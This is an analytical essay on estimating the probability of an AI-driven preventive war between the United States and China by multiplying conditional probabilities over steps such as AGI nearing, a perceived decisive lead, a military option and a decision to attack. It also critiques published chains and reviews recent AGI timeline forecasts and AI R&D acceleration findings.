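# Estimating the probability of AI-driven preventive war as a chain of conditional steps

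## Preventive war, decisive AI leads and the chain rule

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Strategists now ask whether artificial intelligence could cause such a war. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. If one country seemed close to building it, a rival might fear that the balance of power was about to shift permanently, and might attack while it still could. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

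One way to estimate the chance of an AI-driven preventive war is to break it into steps, judge how probable each step would be if the earlier ones had already happened, and multiply the probabilities. Choosing and judging the steps is harder than the arithmetic, and requires some knowledge of why states attack first.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is a state's use of overt armed force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes the two by motive, since a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second and a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later.

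The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War of 1967. Many Israeli leaders believed that an Arab attack was imminent, and Israel struck Egypt and then Syria before it could come. The surprise attack devastated the Arab air forces. Writers on preemption cite this war often, partly because they have few other examples. *Striking First* describes it as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century.

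The usual example of a preventive attack is Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq in 1981. Iraq was not about to attack, but Israel's leaders feared what it might do years later with a nuclear weapon, and they believed their chance to stop the programme was closing. The decision was urgent even though the threat was distant, which is one reason the line between preventive and preemptive attacks can blur in practice. A government watching a rival approach AGI could be in a similar position, with the danger some years away but the last good chance to act coming soon.

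A preventive war can be defined as a preventive attack and the fighting it starts, with at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year. By that definition, the Osirak raid was a preventive attack that did not lead to a preventive war. The distinction matters for any estimate because a raid is much easier to imagine than a war.

Official language is a poor guide to whether an attack was preemptive or preventive. In *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, Keller and Mitchell (2020) describe how the George W. Bush administration spoke of "acting preemptively" in its 2002 security strategy while claiming a right to strike even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, used "preemptive" and "preventive" almost interchangeably. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks and usually rejects preventive ones. Keller and Mitchell classify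 the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive, and they argue that the blurred vocabulary lent it some of the legitimacy of self-defence. Researchers looking for past preventive attacks therefore have to classify cases by what the attackers feared and how soon they expected it, whatever the attackers called them.

### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

War is expensive for both sides, so there should be some bargain that gives each side about what it could expect from fighting and spares both the cost. In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon gave what became a standard explanation of why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. Part of his explanation is that states may be unable to trust each other's promises to keep it.

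Suppose two evenly matched states want the same province. A war would give each an even chance of winning it, but would also kill people and ruin cities, so both would do better to split the province evenly. Suppose also that both know one of them will be strong enough to take the whole province in five years. The rising state offers to let the other keep its half permanently. The declining state has little reason to believe this, because the rising state will gain by demanding more in five years, and no court or police force can hold it to its word. Even if the offer is sincere, the leader who makes it may be out of office by then. The declining state must therefore choose between fighting now on even terms and risking the loss of the whole province later. If the expected loss is large enough relative to the damage from fighting (the formal condition for preventive war makes this comparison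 exact), it attacks, although both states would have done better with a binding promise. Political scientists call this inability to make a binding promise the commitment problem.

A declining state may have a motive to attack if its rival could attack it one day, even if it isn't certain that the rival will. A mistaken belief that power is shifting can create the same motive. In 1914 German leaders believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat, that their ally Austria-Hungary would keep weakening, and that a major European war was coming anyway. *Striking First* counts this reasoning among the powerful causes of the First World War. It also notes that the Germans had overestimated how fast Russia was growing.

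The promise looks especially hard to make with AI. The state ahead in AI development (the leading state) would have to assure its rival (the lagging state) that it will not turn its systems into weapons, and the lagging state would want to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking would require intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own.

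That may be too pessimistic. Vaynman and Volpe themselves propose that leading states and companies agree on distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems, which would at least give inspectors something to look for. Mueller lists transparency and technology-sharing agreements among the ways to make peace more attractive than an attack. Such measures would reduce the commitment problem but not eliminate it, and the lagging state's decision would depend heavily on how much progress they had made by the time AGI seemed near.

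### What a decisive lead would be

Only a decisive lead in AI, one large enough to let its holder dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, would produce a fear of this size. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, so only it counts as a decisive lead here. AI might find submarines that now hide in the ocean, pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that leaves the other side unable to strike back.

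Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a lead could grow that large through AI that does AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that reached the same point a year later would then be ten years of ordinary progress behind the leading state. The process might end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields, which could speed up every kind of weapons research.

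From this, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a superpower would act to stop a rival from pulling far ahead. If the leading state lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, the others would survive only if it let them. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and they hope that the mutual threat will deter such bids. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. They also cite two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These precedents are mixed evidence, though, because the United States attacked neither country and both became nuclear powers.

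Fearon doubts that a decisive lead is possible. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of parts and people would have to work as intended, with no chance to rehearse realistically. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, even enormous growth driven by AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

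This is a strong argument about what AGI could do but a weaker one about whether war will come, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller makes this point in the same volume, and crisis exercises provide a little evidence for it. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That need not mean an attack, but the pattern is what we would expect from the German case.

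### From a story to a calculation

No AI-driven preventive war has happened, so its probability cannot be estimated from past frequency, and Fearon warns that for military events of this sort there can be no real test data behind a probability. Estimates therefore have to rest on judgement, and people who judge the whole event at once tend to describe its probability in words rather than numbers. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. "Low" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and a reader who disagrees cannot easily tell where the disagreement lies.

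Splitting the question into steps makes it possible to use evidence that bears on only part of it. Forecasts of AI progress are evidence about whether AGI is near, military analysis about whether an attack could work, and the historical record about how often leaders have chosen to attack when they could. Some steps lack data, so their estimates will still rest on little more than informed opinion.

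Putting the parts back together requires conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another has happened. For three events the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 40%. If it rains, the bus has a 50% chance of running late. If it rains and the bus is late, a passenger has a 50% chance of missing an appointment. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Now suppose the bus runs late on only 10% of dry days. Its unconditional probability of being late tomorrow, which covers both rain and dry weather, is then 26%. Using 26% as the second factor would give about 5%, half the right answer. The chain rule is exact however strongly the events depend on one another, but each factor must be conditional on all the earlier events.

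The chain for AI-driven preventive war has five steps:

1. AGI nears.
2. Governments come to see one state as the leader in AI.
3. The lagging state thinks that the lead is, or soon will be, decisive.
4. The lagging state has a military option that could stop or slow the leading state.
5. The lagging state's leaders choose force.

The estimate is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, and so on down to the probability of step 5 given the other four. The last factor is the probability that leaders would attack if they believed a rival was about to dominate them and they had a workable plan of attack. It may be reasonable to put this much higher than the probability that Beijing or Washington would bomb a data centre today.

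The chain rule works with any number of steps. Mueller uses two: the AI race has to give leaders a motive for using force, and deterrence has to fail. The first three steps above spell out one such motive, and the other two roughly cover the failure of deterrence. The five steps also describe only one route to war. Burdette and Demelash judge that a state that already had a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack to keep it than a rival would be to attack to prevent it. An attack by the monopolist would need its own chain.

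Small differences in the probabilities of the five steps compound into large differences in the total. If every step has a probability of 50%, the total is about 3%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Few analysts could say what evidence separates an 80% step from a 90% step on a question like this, yet that choice nearly doubles the total. A forecaster who cautiously lowers the estimate for every step can end up with a total that is far too low, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Even lowering just one of five 80% steps to 40% halves the total, from 33% to 16%.

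## Defining the outcome and writing the steps

Because small changes in each step compound, an analyst has to know exactly what each probability refers to. Two people who both put the chance of "a conflict over AI" at 20% may mean very different events, such as a hacked computer system and missiles landing on American soil. The analyst defines the outcome first, because every step has to lead to it. A usable definition specifies which states the estimate covers, what kind of event counts, and the date by which it must happen.

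### Which states, and by what date

The obvious pair of countries is the United States and China. Most writers assume that the United States leads and China would attack, but the roles could reverse. The executive summary of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that American policymakers run a scenario exercise on possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project, and goes no further. The full report suggests military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor of AI incidents. An estimate that covered only Chinese attacks would miss this possibility.

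An invented example illustrates the choices. It covers the United States and China, and either can be the lagging state. It leaves out Russia, which lowers the estimate. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

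Private companies build the most advanced American systems, so the example also needs a rule about whose lead counts. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the separation between company and state matters less than it seems, because the government might buy the capabilities it wants and a rival might overestimate how closely the two are tied. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers took AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. The example therefore treats a company's systems as part of its home country's position.

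A probability also needs a date. If the risk of an attack were a constant 1% a year from 2027, the total would be about 4% by the end of 2030 and 13% by the end of 2040. The example counts only attacks that happen by the end of 2040. If AGI is not near until 2039, the lagging state has little time left to become alarmed, plan and strike. A forecaster who expects AGI late should therefore give the later steps lower probabilities as well.

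### Sabotage, attack or war

The choice of outcome probably affects the answer more than any single step does. Delaney lists six things China might do to hold back an American AI project, from mildest to most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
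- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions at high altitude, which would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States

He thinks the likelihood falls greatly from the top of this list to the bottom. States routinely carry out cyberattacks on one another, but a missile strike on a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside current norms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that even sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

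The example's outcome is an overt attack by the lagging state. Missile strikes and nuclear explosions count, but cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage do not. Assassinations count only if the lagging state carries them out openly. Estimating the probability of war would require one more step, for the chance that the attack escalates into war.

The definition also needs a clause about motive, because the United States and China could fight over something else. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, makes this argument with figures from the prediction market Manifold, which at the time put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If American forces joined such a war, China might well hit American data centres. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting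 over Taiwan had begun.

In the example, an attack counts only if its main purpose is to stop the leading state from getting further ahead in AI. A strike on a Taiwanese chip factory would count if the purpose was to slow American AI, but a strike on a data centre that was helping to run an American naval campaign would not. Some attacks will have mixed purposes, and historians may disagree for decades about which was the main one, but forecasters can still use this condition to exclude attacks made mainly for other reasons.

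The definition also leaves out some wars that AI might cause in other ways. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. A war that began this way would be AI-driven but not preventive, because the attacker would have acted by accident or in the belief that an enemy strike was imminent.

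### What would count as each step

An outsider should be able to look back and say whether each step happened. In the invented example, the definitions are as follows.

1. *AGI nears.* AGI exists, or most members of a panel of AI specialists, named in advance, expect it within two years.
2. *One state leads.* One of the two governments judges, in its internal assessments, that the other country is ahead in AI.
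3. *The lead looks decisive.* The top leaders of the lagging state think it more likely than not that the lead is decisive or will become so within five years.
4. *A military option exists.* The lagging state's planners have told those leaders that an overt attack could delay the leading state's most advanced AI work by at least six months.
5. *Leaders choose force.* The leaders order such an attack, mainly for that purpose, and their forces carry it out.

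Steps 2, 3 and 4 must all hold when the leaders decide. For example, a military option that existed in 2029 is no use to a government that becomes frightened in 2036 if the leading state has since moved its computers underground.

Step 1 uses a panel because nobody can be sure that AGI is two years away until it has arrived. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these may blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable", but a panel can give an answer even then. Using a panel also allows for a false alarm, in which a lagging state attacks because AGI seems close and later learns that the leading state's project had stalled.

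The panel would still need a written standard for AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest, defines it as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. That standard is much harder to meet than one that counts AI that outperforms people at great expense, which is one reason the probability in the title is so low. In the example, AGI means AI that matches competent professionals in most desk-based occupations, whatever it costs to run, because cost probably matters much less to a government worried about its survival than to an employer choosing between a person and a machine.

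Step 2 refers to internal assessments because public statements about who is ahead are weak evidence of what a government believes. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", but an American president would probably say that in any case. They also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about who leads. The definition therefore requires only that the attacker believe it is behind, whether or not the other government agrees.

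Step 3 contains several beliefs. Patell and Guest separate three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage through AI is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. The first two belong in step 3. The third concerns American intentions, which none of the five steps covers. The chain has to include it, because a Chinese leader who expected American dominance but also expected to be left alone would have much less reason to start a war.

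The example puts the leading state's intentions in step 5. A forecaster judging whether leaders would choose force should consider how far those leaders trust the leading state and how they see the risks of attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack, even if the adversary remained worried. Intentions could also get their own step between steps 3 and 4, which would make them harder to forget. Either arrangement works as long as the forecaster counts the doubt about intentions exactly once.

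The threshold in step 3, "more likely than not", is a compromise. Leaders might attack over a one-in-four chance of losing their independence, and the example leaves out such attacks. A lower threshold would include more attacks, but the average government that met it would be less frightened, so step 5 would need a lower probability.

Step 4 depends on what planners tell their leaders, even if the planners are wrong, because leaders who believe in a bad plan can still order it. The six-month threshold comes from Delaney, who uses it for a different purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists ways to interfere with a rival's AI, including poisoned training data, attacks on a data centre's power supply, interference with chip manufacturing and physical attacks on the data centres themselves. A state that could only use poisoned data would fail step 4. A state with both missiles and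 good covert options would pass it, but would be less likely to choose the missiles, which lowers the probability of step 5.

The evidence for steps 3 and 4 might stay in secret archives for decades. This is a weakness, but the whole world would know quickly about an overt attack, so people could check the final forecast soon after 2040 even if they had to wait much longer to find out which of the middle steps had gone wrong.

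### Testing the steps

A list of steps can look sensible and still give the wrong total. A good first check is whether each step is necessary: could the attack happen without it? Suppose an analyst added a sixth step to the example, in which the lagging state issues an ultimatum, and gave it 50%. The total would halve. But states can attack without warning, so all the attacks without an ultimatum would have vanished from the estimate. The full probability of the attack is

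P(attack) = P(attack with an ultimatum) + P(attack without an ultimatum),

and the longer chain gives only the first term.

Borrowing conditions from research on a related question can add unnecessary steps to the chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists what a system of mutual threats to sabotage AI projects would need: clear red lines that each side can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and the will to do so. A preventive attack also requires ability and will, but it doesn't require clear red lines. Clear red lines help threats deter, and without them the leading state may cross a line it didn't know about. They therefore don't belong in the chain as a required step, because their absence could make war more likely.

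The steps also have to be distinct. *trajectories to 2036*, a forum post that lays out possible futures as a branching tree, has separate points for a Chinese strike, American strikes and a major global conflict. The post gives no probabilities and says that these points overlap. Adding the probabilities of overlapping branches counts the same war twice and makes the total too high, whereas overlapping steps in a chain make the estimate too low because the forecaster discounts for the same doubt twice.

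Steps 2 and 3 of the example are at risk of this. A government that thinks its rival has a decisive lead must also think its rival is ahead, so step 3 can't happen without step 2. The split does no harm if the forecaster estimates step 3 on the assumption that step 2 has happened. Suppose that, given that AGI nears, there is a 40% chance that the lagging state comes to believe its rival has a decisive lead. The forecaster might give an 80% chance that it believes its rival is ahead at all and a 50% chance that, if so, it thinks the lead is decisive, which still multiply to 40%. Keeping 40% for step 3 after adding step 2 would wrongly lower the product to 32%. The split is worth keeping because the two steps depend on different evidence. Comparisons of AI systems and computing power help show who is ahead, while whether a lead is decisive depends mostly on nuclear forces and on how fast AI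 could improve itself.

The last check is the order of the steps. The chain rule works in any order, but a poor order can make the probabilities very hard to judge. If the decision to attack came before the military option, the forecaster would first have to estimate the chance of an attack without knowing whether one was feasible. The next step would then add little, because a state that had attacked would almost always have had the option to. It is easier to estimate the chance of having the option first, and then the chance of deciding to use it.

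Expectations complicate this, because what states expect to happen late in the chain can change the probability of an earlier step. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and that the United States may choose not to race visibly if it expects that China would attack and the United States would back down. The forecaster should include such expectations when judging the earlier step. For instance, if fear of attack would make the leading state slow down, steps 1 and 3 should both be less probable than they would be without that fear.

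### A published chain with numbers

Delaney's article contains the closest thing to a published chain for an AI-driven attack. He tests the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, by reducing it to three claims. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it acts to prevent it. If China acts, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%.

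Delaney's 25% is the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, not the chance of war. A successful campaign of cyberattacks followed by a negotiated slowdown would meet that definition. His second claim, which he puts at 60%, covers every action on the list from cyberattacks to nuclear explosions, and he doesn't say how much each contributes to the total.

His three probabilities divide the future into four branches:

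| Branch | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China acts and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The 17% for the last branch isn't a probability of war either, although that branch looks more like war. It includes outcomes short of war. As Delaney mentions, the United States might absorb a series of cyberattacks, move its work into hardened underground data centres, and carry on. The branch also leaves out some wars. China could launch missiles that killed thousands of Americans before the United States backed down, and that war would fall in the 25% branch.

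The two branches in which China acts add up to 42%. To get the probability of an overt attack, a forecaster would have to multiply this by the share of China's campaigns that would include overt force. With arbitrary shares of 10% and 50%, the result would be about 4% and 21% respectively. Delaney doesn't give this share, and it affects the result more than any plausible adjustment to the three numbers Delaney does give.

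Some of Delaney's claims also aren't necessary for his conclusions. He counts his second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months, so the first two claims alone give a 42% chance of that delay, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25% is the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States then backs down. His broader conclusion, that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, doesn't strictly require the second claim, because he allows that threats might be enough without an attack.

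Delaney also writes that he takes the claims as "largely independent" when he multiplies them. He would need that assumption only if he had judged each claim in isolation, but he states the second and third as conditional on the earlier ones. The remark is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about whether the 60% figures are conditional probabilities, especially since he also says that the third claim affects the second.

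Delaney's chain starts later than the five-step example. His first claim is about what China will expect if the United States develops superintelligence, so he assumes most of what steps 1 and 2 would have to establish. He also sets no date. To estimate the probability of an overt attack by 2040, a forecaster would have to multiply his 42% by the chance that the race gets that far in time and by the share of attacks that would be overt. Both corrections would lower the estimate.

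His exercise is still useful. He was asking whether sabotage would slow AI down, and his arithmetic is reasonable for roughly that question. He also published a number for each claim, so readers can see where they disagree with him.

### A published chain without numbers

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write down a chain and then decline to fill it in. They ask whether smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could grow into a war between great powers as AI advances. Their main model multiplies four terms:

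rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation).

A civil war breaks out, great powers back opposing sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and they fail to control the crisis. This route to war differs from a preventive attack, although Kempkey and colleagues mention that an AI arms race could also create preventive motives.

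The formula has a small flaw. It is meant to give the probability of great-power war given that a smaller conflict has occurred, so its first term, the rate of smaller conflicts, should not be in the product. Including it gives something closer to the expected number of great-power wars that smaller conflicts produce in a period. This matters in practice because smaller conflicts are common. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and a first term of 61 cannot be a probability.

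A second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and by a factor for how much smaller conflicts destabilise relations between the great powers. A factor of 1 means smaller conflicts make no difference. Kempkey and colleagues assess only this factor and take the other two terms as given.

Kempkey and colleagues express all their verdicts in words. As AI advances, they judge that escalation and great-power involvement in proxy wars are "likely" to increase, and that the capacity for de-escalation is "somewhat likely" to deteriorate. These words come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use to tie verbal judgements to ranges of probability. It would be a mistake to convert them back into numbers and multiply, because "likely" here means that the rate will probably rise, and a rate can rise from 1%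 to 2%. They say they are confident about the direction of the changes but not their size.

They are cautious partly because the rates vary so much between pairs of states. They cite research finding that about 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of international conflict. An average across all pairs would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for the South China Sea or for India and Pakistan. This is also a reason to choose the pair of states before estimating anything.

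They have even less historical evidence to use. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts, and none became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Zero cases out of, say, 40 independent conflicts would still be compatible with a risk of up to about 7% per conflict, so the record doesn't show that the risk was tiny. Nor does it show which term kept the total low. A true risk of 1% per conflict could come from a 50% chance of involvement, a 40% chance of escalation and a 5% chance that de-escalation fails. It could also come from a 10% chance each of involvement and escalation, with de-escalation always failing. If AI later raised the chance of failed de-escalation from 5% to 25%, the risk in the first case would rise to 5%. In the second case it would stay at 1%, because de-escalation was already certain to fail.

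Kempkey and colleagues argue for something like the first case. They think the Cold War pressures were strong and that careful crisis management contained them, sometimes barely. Their numerical evidence includes a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies. In 41.4% of these, the adversary escalated anyway. But this figure measures how often commitments to allies failed, so it would be wrong to use it in the model as the rate at which proxy wars escalate.

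Kempkey and colleagues express risk in words instead of numbers, which is defensible because the evidence is thin and they want mainly to show that smaller conflicts deserve more study. But nobody can use their model to tell whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. They acknowledge that the increase they describe may be small.

### Chains for neighbouring questions

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates the probability of war, but treats war as an obstacle to AGI. The paper multiplies the probabilities of the technical and industrial steps that AGI would need by the probabilities that various disasters do not derail it. Given a world otherwise on track for AGI, it puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI at 75%. The chance that war derails AGI is therefore 30%, so the main chain includes a factor of 70%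 for the chance that it does not.

The 40% is much higher than most people would give for a preventive attack over AI, but it mostly reflects the danger of a war over Taiwan, whatever the cause. In that chain a war prevents AGI from arriving, whereas in the five-step chain the approach of AGI leads to an attack. Both could be true of the same century, and a careful forecaster would use the first chain when estimating the second. If a war over Taiwan would set AI back by years, the risk of that war should already lower the probability that AGI is near by 2040, and subtracting it again at a later step would count it twice.

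Nobody appears to have published a complete chain, with a probability for each step, for an overt preventive attack caused by AI. Burdette and Demelash come close in structure with a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, but they don't multiply probabilities. Rendall and colleagues also argue qualitatively.

Patell and Guest observe that writers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and they place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. Some of the disagreement may arise because writers are estimating different outcomes. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage, which could range from covert interference with a training run to a strike on a data centre. Someone could agree that sabotage is very likely and still think war very unlikely.

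## Probabilities for AGI nearing, a perceived lead and a lead thought decisive

The amount of evidence declines over the first three steps. Many people have published forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Fewer have tried to measure how far ahead the United States is, and outsiders know very little about whether leaders in either country think such a lead could be decisive.

### When AGI might look near

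For step one, the forecaster estimates the chance that, by the end of 2040, AGI exists or most of the panel expects it within two years. Governments would decide whether to attack based on their own judgement, but they usually keep it secret, so the forecaster uses the panel's instead. A government could become alarmed earlier than the panel if its spies learned of a breakthrough that a company had not announced, or later if its leaders paid little attention to AI.

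Three forecasts show how widely informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The website Metaculus averages the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. Its forecast, described in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, is based on nearly 2,000 responses.

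| Forecast | Date | What has to exist | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | April–May 2026 | Commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
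| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including general robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

The superforecasters were close to the experts, with a median year of 2047.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition too strict in one way, since robots lag behind other kinds of AI, and too lax in another, since it doesn't require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. But the definitions in the first two rows are both very demanding, and the forecasts still differ enormously. The standard in the running example is easier to meet than either, because it requires only AI that matches competent professionals in most desk-based occupations, at any cost. A forecaster who borrows these numbers for step one should therefore raise them.

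The forecasts also rest on different evidence. The AI Futures Project made its forecast days after new findings about how much AI speeds up AI research, and the other two are months older.

### AI that does AI research

The findings came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine internal data and interview staff between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

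Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model showed less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

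Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. The company has shared a graph showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and get a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, without allowing for any further speed-up from automation. Employees' opinions are weaker evidence. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

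METR's central estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

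Outsiders can't settle these doubts from the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

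Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds contrary evidence at OpenAI and Google, where AI used internally can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released the same detail. His findings could therefore be compatible with METR's. Models may be improving very quickly at well-defined tasks while remaining unreliable at the messy ones that fill most jobs.

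The AI Futures Project may also have overreacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. Lifland's median moved by about three years after a single report, so it could easily move back after the next one.

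But cautious forecasters have done badly lately. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

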